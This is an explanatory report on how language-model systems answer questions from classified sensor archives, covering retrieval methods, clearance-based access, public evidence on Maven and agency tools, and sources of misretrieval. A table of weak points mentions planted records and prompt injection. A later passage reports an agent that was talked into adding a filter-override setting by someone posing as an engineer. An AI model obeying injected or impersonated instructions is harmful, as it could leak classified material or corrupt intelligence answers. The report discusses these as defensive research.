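# Asking classified sensor archives questions in plain language: reliability, access control and security

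## How does an AI answer a question from a classified sensor archive?

A sensor archive stores recorded sensor data, such as satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals, along with analysts' reports on them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold large archives. Analysts used to have to know which database to search and how to write a query for it, or ask a colleague who knew. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make this easier. The analyst types a question in ordinary words, software searches for relevant records, and the model writes an answer.

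Most published measurements of such systems come from unclassified ones that run on public satellite images or civilian ship traffic. A classified archive can use the same designs, but the published accuracy figures apply less well to it. It also restricts who may see which record, and that changes what counts as a right answer.

### What an archive holds

Each record in an archive is one image, track, measurement or report. *OSGR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each item in a satellite and climate archive by the area it covers, the time it was acquired, the physical quantity it contains, and metadata such as resolution.

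A military archive has more layers. The lowest is the raw data, meaning pixels and signals. Metadata describe the data by time, place, sensor and often cloud cover. The next layer is automatic detections, which computer-vision programs produce when they find and name objects in an image, and the top layer is analysts' written reports. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources through that platform in 2024, and the relevant kinds include drone video, several types of radar, signals intelligence and documents. Human analysts review the labels that the vision programs attach, and assistants based on language models can query the detections.

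A language model that searches detections uses the output of a separate detection program, not the image itself. If that program missed a ship, the model can't find it, however the question is worded.

### Who may see what

Each record in a classified archive carries a label that states its classification level and any further limits on who may see it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three American levels by the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance is the highest level a person is approved to see, but two people with the same clearance may be allowed to see different records. One reason is that the order also requires a need to know, meaning that the person's task must call for the information. Another is that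 some material is held in compartments, which the American standards institute NIST defines as non-hierarchical groupings that control access more finely than levels alone. For compartmented intelligence about sources and methods, the Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)* lists four requirements: a Top Secret clearance, a need to know, a separate approval and a separate nondisclosure agreement.

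### The harbour example

For example, an invented archive holds ten records from one week in one harbour, and an analyst wants to know on which days the cargo ship *Orsa* was at berth 4. Every user may see records marked "open".

| No. | Time | Record | What it shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday morning | Satellite image | *Orsa* at berth 4 | Open |
| 2 | Monday afternoon | Satellite image | Container terminal | Open |
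| 3 | Tuesday morning | Satellite image | Cloud over berth 4 | Open |
| 4 | Wednesday morning | Satellite image | *Orsa* at berth 4 | Open |
| 5 | Wednesday night | Radar image | *Orsa* at berth 4 | Secret |
| 6 | Thursday midday | Drone video | *Orsa* at berth 4 | Secret |
| 7 | Thursday afternoon | Ship-tracking data | Tugs at the outer anchorage | Open |
| 8 | Friday morning | Analyst's report on an intercepted signal | *Orsa* at berth 4 | Top Secret |
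| 9 | Saturday morning | Satellite image | Fuel pier | Open |
| 10 | Sunday night | Radar image | Dry dock | Secret |

Suppose that everyone who asks has a need to know and that no compartments apply. A user without a clearance can see six records, two of which show the ship, so the answer is two days, Monday and Wednesday. A user with a Secret clearance can see nine records. Four show the ship, but two of those are from Wednesday, so the answer is three days, Monday, Wednesday and Thursday. Only a user with a Top Secret clearance can see all ten records, which give an answer of four days, Monday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday.

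All three answers are right as long as they don't go beyond the records they are based on. Nobody can say that the *Orsa* was away on Tuesday, because cloud hid the berth. There is no record of berth 4 for the weekend.

Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose a design for systems that use NATO's clearance levels. Every document has one level, every user has one clearance, and the search returns only documents that the user may read. They did not test the design, so the paper does not show whether such filters work in practice.

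### Finding records by similarity

In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches records and a language model then writes an answer from them. There are two main ways to fetch the records.

One route compares content. A neural network converts each record, or a text description of it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the content, so that similar content lies close together. A vector index is a database that stores these lists and finds the ones closest to the embedding of a question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's list $q$ and the record's list $r$:

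$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of the lists' lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses three. Suppose the harbour question becomes (1, 2, 2) and the description of Monday's berth image becomes (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 8 and both lists have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. If the fuel pier becomes (2, −1, 2), it ranks lower, with a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a satellite archive in which the software scales every embedding to length 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

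The index then keeps the $k$ records with the highest scores, a step called top-k selection. With $k = 3$, the user with a Top Secret clearance gets at most three records, and so at most three of the four days, however good the ranking is.

Searching images with words takes an extra step, because a network trained only on images produces embeddings that can't be compared directly with text. Walsh, Fawcett and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings*, added this step for a worldwide archive of images from Sentinel-2, a public European satellite programme. They divided the archive into tiles about 5 km on a side and computed an image embedding for each. Then they had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describe 100,000 randomly chosen tiles. They adjusted the model's instructions until distances between the descriptions roughly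 tracked distances between the images. The system first compares a question with the descriptions, then uses the best-matching tiles as example images to search the whole archive. The best of their four settings kept 15 results from the text search and 30 from the image search.

They tested it on 76 questions about floods, wildfires and droughts in 2024. For 31.6% of the questions, the system found a tile within 50 km of a confirmed disaster. It did best on British floods, at 50%, compared with about 2% for random picks, and scored zero on American wildfires. These were searches of open data for a kind of place, with a generous radius. The harbour question concerns one ship, the *Orsa*, at one berth in one week, and a single 5 km tile could hold the entire port. The experiment shows that the method can narrow down a very large archive, but not that it can find a particular ship.

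### Turning the question into a query

The other route, query translation, turns a plain-language question into a formal database query or into an API call, a structured request that one program sends to another. For the harbour, a language model might produce this in SQL, the standard language of databases:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT DATE(d.seen_at)
FROM detections d, places p
WHERE d.ship_name = 'ORSA'
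  AND p.name = 'Berth 4'
  AND ST_Contains(p.outline, d.position)
  AND d.seen_at >= '2026-03-02'
  AND d.seen_at <  '2026-03-09';
```

The function ST_Contains tests whether the ship's position lies inside the outline of the berth, and DISTINCT keeps Wednesday from being counted twice. Every result must match the week and the berth, whereas in a similarity search they only affect a record's score. The database also returns every match, not just the top $k$. But the query can find only what a person or program has entered in the right columns. Friday's record is a prose report, so unless it also has a row in the table of detections, the query returns three days instead of four.

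The closest public match comes from civilian port control. *VTS-LLM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates vessel-traffic operators' questions into SQL over four tables: the latest ship positions, sampled positions, zone outlines, and warnings about close encounters. The system first matches names in the question to database entries, so that "the strait" means one particular polygon. It also looks up local terms and navigation rules. After drafting a query, the model checks it for errors and corrects it. On the researchers' own test set, with a metric that penalises serious errors more heavily, the system scored 89.72% on formally worded questions but 72.60% on the same questions in the clipped, command-like wording that a duty officer in a hurry is likely to use.

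*TERRAQ* (Kefalidis, Plas and Koubarakis, 2025) describes the translation in more detail. Its example is a request for images from January 2021 of rivers within 2 km of towns and forests in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, with under 10% cloud. One component links the region's name to its entry in the database. Others identify the feature types (river, town, forest), map "in" and "away from" to geometric functions, attach "2 km" to the distance and "10%" to cloud cover, and convert the month to 2021-01. A last component combines the results into one query. On a public set of geographic questions, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44% of the time, with no credit for partly correct answers. That set contains no dates, so it doesn't test date handling, which the harbour question depends on.

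If an archive offers an API, the language model needs the API's schema, which formally describes the requests the API accepts. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model receives the schema of a commercial image catalogue and more than 500 lines of instructions, then fills in the request. Moving the system to another catalogue means swapping the schema.

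The model does not read the data directly, mainly because there is too much of it. Merten, Dejaegere and Sakr (2025), in *Using LLMs for Analyzing AIS Data*, tried both approaches on AIS data, the position signals that ships broadcast. To fit one day of data from 300 ships around Denmark into a model, they had to thin the tracks to one position every five minutes and drop most of the columns. One of their 27 test questions, which asks which ship did not go to sea that day, is close to the harbour case, and answering it requires both the tracks and the locations of the ports.

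### From records to an answer

However the records were found, they go into the model's prompt with the question. Images require a vision-language model, while tracks and reports can be supplied as text. The model then generates its answer in small pieces of text, each a likely continuation of everything before it. The records make a faithful answer likely but don't guarantee one, because the model can also draw on patterns from its training and nothing in the procedure ties each sentence to a record.

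The answer needs its own classification label. An Obama administration order requires anyone who summarises classified information to carry the sources' markings forward to the new document. An answer that names Thursday is Secret because it relies on a Secret video, even though its sentence about Monday comes from an open image. The rule applies to people, who must be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, so a human user or office presumably has to be responsible for the marking on a machine-written answer.

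### Agents that search more than once

A single search is often not enough, as Friday's report shows. An agent is a program in which the language model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it has enough to answer. On the harbour question, for a user with a Top Secret clearance, the agent might first run the SQL query and get Monday, Wednesday and Thursday. It might then search the image catalogue for the missing days and find Tuesday's picture, with a high cloud-cover figure in its metadata. A similarity search over the reports would then find Friday's report. The agent could now give four days in its answer and mark Tuesday as unknown.

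Some systems divide this work among several agents. In *GeoFaham* (2026), a system for disaster response, one agent writes spatial SQL, another searches image catalogues by place, time and cloud cover, and a third runs calculations on the images. The agents pass each other identifiers and short descriptions, and ordinary software handles the geometry, so the language model never has to copy raw coordinates.

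More steps also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Yu and colleagues report that agents without a clear structure to limit their search often select the wrong records, places or time windows, or repeat tool calls needlessly. Their method has the agent first decide which kinds of measurement could support an answer, and only then look for records that fit the place and time. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this raised accuracy from 49.3% to 63.7% on unclassified questions about the environment and disasters. The agent still took about two and a half times as many steps as it needed. Newer models may well do better, but they can make the same kinds of mistakes.

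### Where an answer can go wrong, leak or be tampered with

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the route from archive to answer into six stages and locate attacks along it. Ordinary errors enter along the same route. For the *Orsa*, the weak points look like this:

| Stage | Error | Leak | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A detector gives the ship the wrong name | Someone labels Thursday's video too low | Someone plants a false report that she sailed on Tuesday |
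| Indexing | A description leaves out the berth | Embeddings of secret text sit in an index with weaker protection | The planted report uses wording close to the expected question |
| Retrieval | $k$ is too small, or the query has the wrong week | A faulty filter passes Friday's report to an uncleared user | An attacker alters the question or the search program |
| Prompt assembly | The software cuts a long report before the relevant line | Records from a better-cleared user's session stay in the prompt | A record brings a hidden instruction with it |
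| Writing | The model turns Tuesday's cloud into an absence | An answer marked open repeats a secret detail | The model obeys the hidden instruction |
| Delivery | The reader takes two days for the whole week | Several permitted answers add up to a protected fact | A planted link in the answer leads the reader astray |

The hidden instruction is an example of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text supplied as data as if it were a command. Concern about what separate facts reveal in combination predates language models. The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

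Researchers have studied these stages unevenly. The survey includes 64 studies that mainly present attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker plants something in the archive before any search runs, and in 16 the attacker extracts protected content. Of the 56 studies that mainly present defences, only four present defences for the archive itself. These counts reflect where researchers have looked, which may not be where a classified system is weakest.

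## Where are such systems in use, and what is publicly known about them?

The best-documented system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Officials have also described experiments and plans at several American intelligence agencies. Their statements are hard to compare because "AI" can refer to any of three jobs.

Automatic detection identifies objects, such as the *Orsa* in Monday's picture of the harbour. A language model that summarises condenses text it has already received, such as Friday's report. Searching an archive in plain language means finding the records relevant to a question, such as every record that shows the *Orsa* at berth 4. A system can detect ships and summarise reports very well and still miss Thursday's video, so doing well at those tasks is only weak evidence that it searches well.

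### Maven's data and users

Project Maven began in 2017 with detection. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that intelligence analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform's many sources now also include flight paths and ship trackers. Palantir, which builds the platform, connects these sources through what it calls an ontology, a layer that ties data to the real things they describe. For the harbour archive, an ontology would have one entry for the *Orsa*, linked to the satellite images, the drone video and the intercept report. A question about the ship could then reach all of them if the links are correct.

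Stanley told the subcommittee on 14 May 2026 that Maven had "over 50 thousand users". Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that another Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by 22 September. The Marine Corps used to give accounts only to selected units, and only on the military's Secret network. Terrill (2026) writes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, under an agreement of 1 October, all Marine commands can get accounts on any network their people are allowed to use.

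Use jumped during the 38-day air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that use rose 89% month to month on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones. Peak daily use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose 4,425%, to about 45 times the earlier level, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day.

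None of these figures separates archive searches from other work. They also don't measure quality, because an agent that needlessly repeats a search uses more tokens than one that finds the right record at once.

### What Maven's users ask it to do

Detection is the easiest of the three jobs to document. CSIS describes vision models that find possible targets in live satellite or drone imagery and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the targets already detected. This example shows faster delivery and detection, which don't require anyone to query the archive.

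There is also good evidence that Maven summarises documents. The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. According to Terrill, officials also say that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, though "processes" could mean anything from indexing a page to summarising it. At that volume, a mistake on one page in a thousand would affect 6,000 pages a day.

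US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo, gave a more specific example. During the Iran campaign, its technical staff built a tool that read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, for instance because a country had restricted overflights. If the tool misses a cable that matters, that is a misretrieval, even if it summarises the others well.

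Transcom also provides the clearest public example of someone querying Maven data in plain language. Its AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent that a bot goes through a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows. Each morning, the commander can ask what happened in the last 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said this used to take four or five people hours.

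The morning summary is a fairly easy retrieval problem because the question and the time window are the same every day, and the bot has already gone through the data. Answering the harbour question, by contrast, requires finding every sighting of one ship across several kinds of sensor. Samuelson gave no figure for how often the morning summary was wrong.

Most of the public evidence about wider searches comes from Palantir. CSIS says the company's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven. One of the platform's tools analyses documents that users upload, which is closer to summarising than to searching an archive. Another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and software. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst questioning such an assistant about a battlefield, but the scenario was invented and the capabilities were still plans.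 In March 2026, the company described a working link that sent an outside program's detections to Maven, where AI agents could query them in ordinary language. A vendor's example can show that the systems work together, but not how often an agent finds all the relevant records.

Press accounts of the Iran war tend to merge the three jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), citing the Washington Post, describes Maven and Anthropic's model Claude together sifting classified data and suggesting hundreds of targets. It doesn't separate what the vision programs found from what Claude contributed.

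### GenAI.mil and other document assistants

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, often appears in the same announcements as Maven but is mainly a general assistant. The examples Stanley gave Congress were agents that search the US legal code and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. An unnamed Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to write operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months. None of these uses involves sensor records.

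The usage figures are also imprecise. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department (until recently Defense Department) release of 1 May 2026, reported 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Two weeks later, Stanley's statement gave figures of over 1.2 million users and over 60,000 agents. The two counts may define an agent differently, but neither source gives a definition.

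The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, also searches in plain language but has a narrower use. It answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved documents, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That collection is small and vetted, whereas an intelligence archive contains conflicting reports and poor images.

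### The intelligence agencies

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, has the plan closest to the harbour question. Breaking Defense's *‘AI gold mine’* reports that the agency's data director, Mark Munsell, said in August 2024 that it had started training AI on its images together with millions of analysts' reports about them. He said staff would then be able to ask the AI whether it had ever seen a certain activity or object in a certain part of the world.

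That would be plain-language search of a classified sensor archive. But Munsell called the work early experiments, and no results appear to be public. It is also unclear how the finished system would answer. If the training teaches it to match words with images, it can return the images for an analyst to look at. If it answers from what it learned in training, the analyst may get a "yes" with no record attached. Munsell said a human expert should always double-check the AI, especially where a military strike might follow.

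The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has said more about collecting images than about searching them. On 6 May 2026, its director said AI could make tasking, or telling satellites what to collect, something like a conversation (NRO, 2026). He also said AI can make data easier to discover, and he promised rigorous testing. The office's announcement includes no test results and names no search system.

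The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals, said in September 2026 that AI would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). One use the agency is exploring is triage, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. Triage ranks incoming records by how urgently an analyst should look at them, before anyone has asked a question. The CIA also plans to use AI for triage, and to have "AI coworkers" help analysts draft and edit their judgments.

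NSA officials have also described using AI to summarise raw intelligence and transcribe speech, as the civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) noted in a request for the agency's records. Both tasks are separate from search, but transcription errors can affect search results. If the software transcribes a ship's name incorrectly in an intercepted call, a search of the transcripts for that name will miss the call.

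A desktop tool called "Ask Mary" may let NSA staff put questions to a model directly, but the evidence is weak. RedState, a partisan outlet, cites unnamed former officials for the name in *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) and doesn't describe what data the tool can reach. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, declined to identify the agency's models. He said a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" their output and the agency's compliance with the law, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

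A plain-language interface also can't search systems it isn't connected to. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2026 that valuable intelligence still sits in disconnected systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. If the harbour's drone video were in one of those systems, even a user with the right clearance would get an answer that left out Thursday, and the answer might not show that anything was missing.

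### Commercial models on classified networks

Claude was at first the only commercial model on the Pentagon's classified network. According to a CSIS explainer, it had provided all of Maven's language-model functions up to the time the explainer was written. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a contract change that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude and removed Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

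On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6, the department's cloud category for Secret data, and on the more restricted Impact Level 7. The department expects better "data synthesis" but names no specific application. The agreements allow these companies' products to run on systems that hold classified data, but they don't show that anyone uses the products to search an archive. US Cyber Command and the NSA have also set up a task force on how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico.

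CSIS could not determine which of the new models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. A different model may translate the same question into a different query or summarise the same records differently, so any test results the Pentagon has for Claude would not automatically apply to the replacement.

At the conference Harper covered, Mazol said the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and he asked Congress to fund secure ones. Plans like the NGA's therefore depend on secure computing capacity as well as good records.

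### Allied forces

Some NATO allies use Maven, according to CSIS, but its explainer doesn't specify which functions they have. Stanley's statement to Congress mentions Sky Blue, a shared digital environment in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. It hosts the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's main store of data for warfighting and intelligence. Sky Blue shows that allies share data and software with the Pentagon, but Stanley's description doesn't establish whether a British, Ukrainian or NATO analyst can question a sensor archive through a language model.

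### Claims of speed and missing error rates

Officials mostly cite speed as evidence that these systems work. Stanley told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define either measure or give an error rate. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the language models or test whether their answers agree with the records.

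Faster answers are less useful if the records are out of date. Breaking Defense notes that strikes on the first day of the Iran campaign killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. The outlet does not connect the strikes to a language model's answer, but a model that accurately summarised an outdated record would still give a wrong answer.

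Stanley says that his office tests its algorithms diligently. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary on 6 July that neither Congress nor the public had received meaningful details of that testing or of the safeguards against mistakes. She pointed out that the department's evidence of success was how much its staff used AI. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for the same task.

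Some official scrutiny has taken place out of public view. In August 2021 the Pentagon and the NSA announced a joint inspector-general evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into its signals intelligence, and the ACLU cited it in its request for records. An Army memo on a command-and-control prototype is public, but it concerns security controls. There appear to be no public independent measurements of how accurately any of these systems answers questions from classified data, how often they miss relevant records, or how often they show users something above their clearance.

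## Why does a search return the wrong records or miss the right ones?

A search can return records that have nothing to do with the question, and it can miss records that would have answered it. Both count as misretrieval. Precision is the share of the returned records that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant records that the search returned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant records returned}}{\text{all records returned}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant records returned}}{\text{all relevant records}}$$

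Suppose a user with a Top Secret clearance asks which days the *Orsa* was at berth 4. The search returns four records: Monday's image, Wednesday morning's image, Wednesday night's radar image and Tuesday's image, which shows only cloud. Three of the four show the ship, so precision is 3/4. Five records in the archive place the ship at the berth, so recall is 3/5. The model then answers "Monday and Wednesday". Both days are correct and supported by records, but the answer omits Thursday and Friday and doesn't indicate that any days are missing.

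The user can check precision by opening the four records. Checking recall is much harder, because someone has to know what else the archive holds. Recall also depends on the user's clearance. The same search has a recall of 3/4 for a user with a Secret clearance, who can't see Friday's report.

All the measurements of search quality below come from unclassified systems, but the types of error should carry over to a classified archive.

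### Dates, places and units

When a language model translates a question into a query, a mistake in the translation can make the search fail. Many of these mistakes involve dates. Ellis, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language*, built a system for IBM and NASA that extracts an area, a date and a type of event, such as a flood, from each question. With help from domain scientists, they wrote over 100 questions with expected answers and tested versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family from Meta. Accuracy was about 99% on the nine measures that didn't involve interpreting dates, but the models fell short by up to 35% on dates.

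Not all of those failures would have led to the wrong records. In a test of the largest model, 17% of answers failed mainly because the model didn't follow the date instructions, for instance by listing every day in a range instead of the first and last. Another 3% were clear mistakes, such as reading "last season" as the same season a year earlier. In the remaining 2%, the question had more than one reasonable reading, since "this week" can start on a Sunday or a Monday.

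The team's own test set had similar problems. In 42 of the pairs, the expected answer assumed a current date that the question didn't give, and four expected dates were off by one day. People had checked the set several times, but the team found these errors only after a language model had also checked it.

An analyst who asks about "last week" on Wednesday 11 March might mean Monday to Sunday or the previous seven days. If the system searches the previous seven days, it misses the image of the *Orsa* from Monday 2 March. Newer models probably calculate dates better, but they can't determine which period the analyst meant. The system has to prompt the analyst to choose, or at least show the dates it searched.

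Searches by place name fail when the question and the archive use different names for the same place. While building TerraQ, the satellite-archive system described earlier, Kefalidis and colleagues found that many places in their data had only a local name, such as "Roma" for Rome. They used a language model to translate 56,657 such names into English.

Even when the system finds the right place, it can get the spatial relation wrong. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists vague concepts and misidentified relations among the known difficulties, and notes that language models don't generalise the idea of a neighbourhood. *GS-QA* (2026), a set of test questions about geography, gives an example in which replacing Los Angeles airport with Las Vegas, which lies in the opposite direction, left the answer unchanged. In the harbour, a query for ships inside the outline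 of berth 4 would miss the *Orsa* if her recorded position were a few metres outside it.

Unit errors are simpler, but they can be large. TerraQ's distance filter works in metres. If a translator passed on the "2" from "within 2 km" without converting it, the database would search a radius of two metres and find almost nothing. "Five miles" is also ambiguous, since it could mean about 8.0 km in land miles or 9.3 km in nautical miles.

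### Negation, counting and valid queries for the wrong thing

Suppose the analyst asks on which days the *Orsa* was *not* at berth 4. The obvious query lists every day of the week with no matching row in the detections table. That table has rows for Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, so the query returns Tuesday, Friday, Saturday and Sunday. No record shows that the ship was away on any of those four days. Cloud hid the berth on Tuesday, Friday's report places the ship there, and no record covers the berth at the weekend. The query is valid SQL, but it counts a missing row as evidence that the ship was absent. TerraQ has a component for "and", but Kefalidis and colleagues describe none for "not".

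Counting goes wrong in a similar way. The table holds four detections of the *Orsa* on three days. A query that counts rows gives 4, one that counts different days gives 3, and the ship may have made only one visit. For the user with a Top Secret clearance, 4 is the right number of days, but only because the query counts Wednesday twice and Friday's row is missing. A similarity search can't count matches, because it returns $k$ records however many match.

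Kefalidis and colleagues could not find a public test set for questions to satellite archives, so they tested TerraQ on general geography, using a version of GeoQuestions1089. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) describes GeoQuestions1089 as 1,089 factual questions about the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece. They switched off an optional language model that corrects TerraQ's queries, because they had trained it on the same questions. TerraQ's overall accuracy was 44%, compared with 40% for the same group's earlier system, which filled in fixed query templates. TerraQ's accuracy ranged from 23% to 73% across nine categories of question, and the older system did better in three of them.

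The strict scoring may understate TerraQ's usefulness, since an analyst can easily discard one extra image. But good results on general geography would not show that TerraQ finds the right satellite images, which is its purpose.

A query can also be valid but unrelated to what the user wanted. When Ellis and colleagues added crops as a third type of event, the smallest Llama model kept answering "flood" or "burn scars" to questions that mentioned only crops, and these answers passed the check for a valid event type. The largest model usually left out the event type and gave an error message. That broke the formatting rules, but a user would at least have noticed the problem.

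In the satellite-catalogue study by Gao and colleagues, one agent holds the conversation and another writes the catalogue request. They report that the requests matched the catalogue's required format with "100% accuracy", which means the catalogue could always read them. They did not report whether the requests returned the right images, and a correctly formatted request can still specify the wrong week.

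They also had a second language model pose as a user and try to talk the system into bad behaviour over five turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, attempts to tamper with catalogue requests averaged 0.09, but a few reached 1. In those cases, the attacker claimed to be someone like a back-end engineer and got the agent to add harmful settings, including one to override all filters. The guardrail agent blocked every attack, but the team found it too rigid for normal conversation and left it off for most experiments.

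### Near-duplicates and rare terms

Similarity search avoids these translation errors because it needs no formal query, but it has other problems, such as confusing near-duplicates. One embedding represents a whole image or document, so a small detail has little effect on it. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that a high similarity score can therefore reflect a general resemblance rather than the one part of the image that matters. Two images of berth 4, one with the *Orsa* and one with another cargo ship of the same size, could have almost the same embedding.

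Near-duplicates also use up places in the results. With $k = 3$, the search might return Monday's image and both of Wednesday's. All three are relevant, so precision is perfect, but they cover only two of the four days.

Embedding search is also weak on rare terms. The model learns from general text, which may contain a ship's name or a sensor's code only a few times, if at all. Keyword search handles such terms better. The standard method, BM25, scores a record by how many of the question's words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the archive, so the name "Orsa" would count for much more than "ship".

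Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, compared these methods on descriptions of 8,058 NASA datasets. A language model wrote questions from the abstracts of published papers, and a dataset counted as relevant to a question if the paper behind that question had cited it. The table shows recall within the first 10 and the first 100 results on 4,234 test questions.

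| Search method | Recall in first 10 | Recall in first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings without further training | 7.6% | 26.3% |
| BM25 keyword search | 10.8% | 30.3% |
| Embeddings trained on similar questions | 36.3% | 69.6% |
| Trained embeddings plus BM25 | 36.9% | 70.9% |
| Separate trained scorer | 36.1% | 77.0% |
| Separate trained scorer plus BM25 | 42.8% | 80.2% |

The separate scorer is a small neural network that uses the embeddings of a question and a dataset to estimate how well they match. Combining it with BM25, which is called hybrid search, raised recall in the first 10 results by almost 7 points, but hybrid search added less than 1 point with the trained embeddings. Training made by far the biggest difference, even though the untrained embeddings came from a model already adapted to NASA's scientific language. To get the same gain, an agency would need thousands of past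 questions matched with the records that answered them.

These recall figures are rough, since a dataset can be suitable even if the paper didn't cite it. So the researchers also had a language model judge whether each result measured what the question needed. By that standard, 29% of the first five results were relevant for the hybrid with the best recall, compared with 34% for the trained embeddings plus BM25. The better choice depends on whether the user would rather discard irrelevant records or risk missing relevant ones.

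### Combinations of conditions

A question with several conditions picks out a particular set of records. "*Orsa*", "berth 4" and "this week" together pick out five of the ten records in the harbour archive. Another question might pick out a different five, and there are 252 possible sets of five. A search system that can handle any question must be able to put each of these sets at the top of its results.

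Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that $d$, the number of entries in each embedding, must reach a certain minimum if, for every set of $k$ records in an archive of $n$, some question scores each record in the set at least $2\gamma$ higher than each record outside it.

If two questions pick out different sets, each has a record in its set that the other lacks, and the two questions must rank these records in opposite orders. It follows that their embeddings are at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. Since every embedding has length 1, all these balls fit inside one large ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. In $d$ dimensions the large ball has $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, and this limits how many sets there can be:

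$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d \quad\text{and so}\quad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, embeddings for the harbour archive need at least 3 entries, since $\log 252 / \log 11 \approx 2.3$. For a million records, they need at least 425 entries for sets of 100 and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

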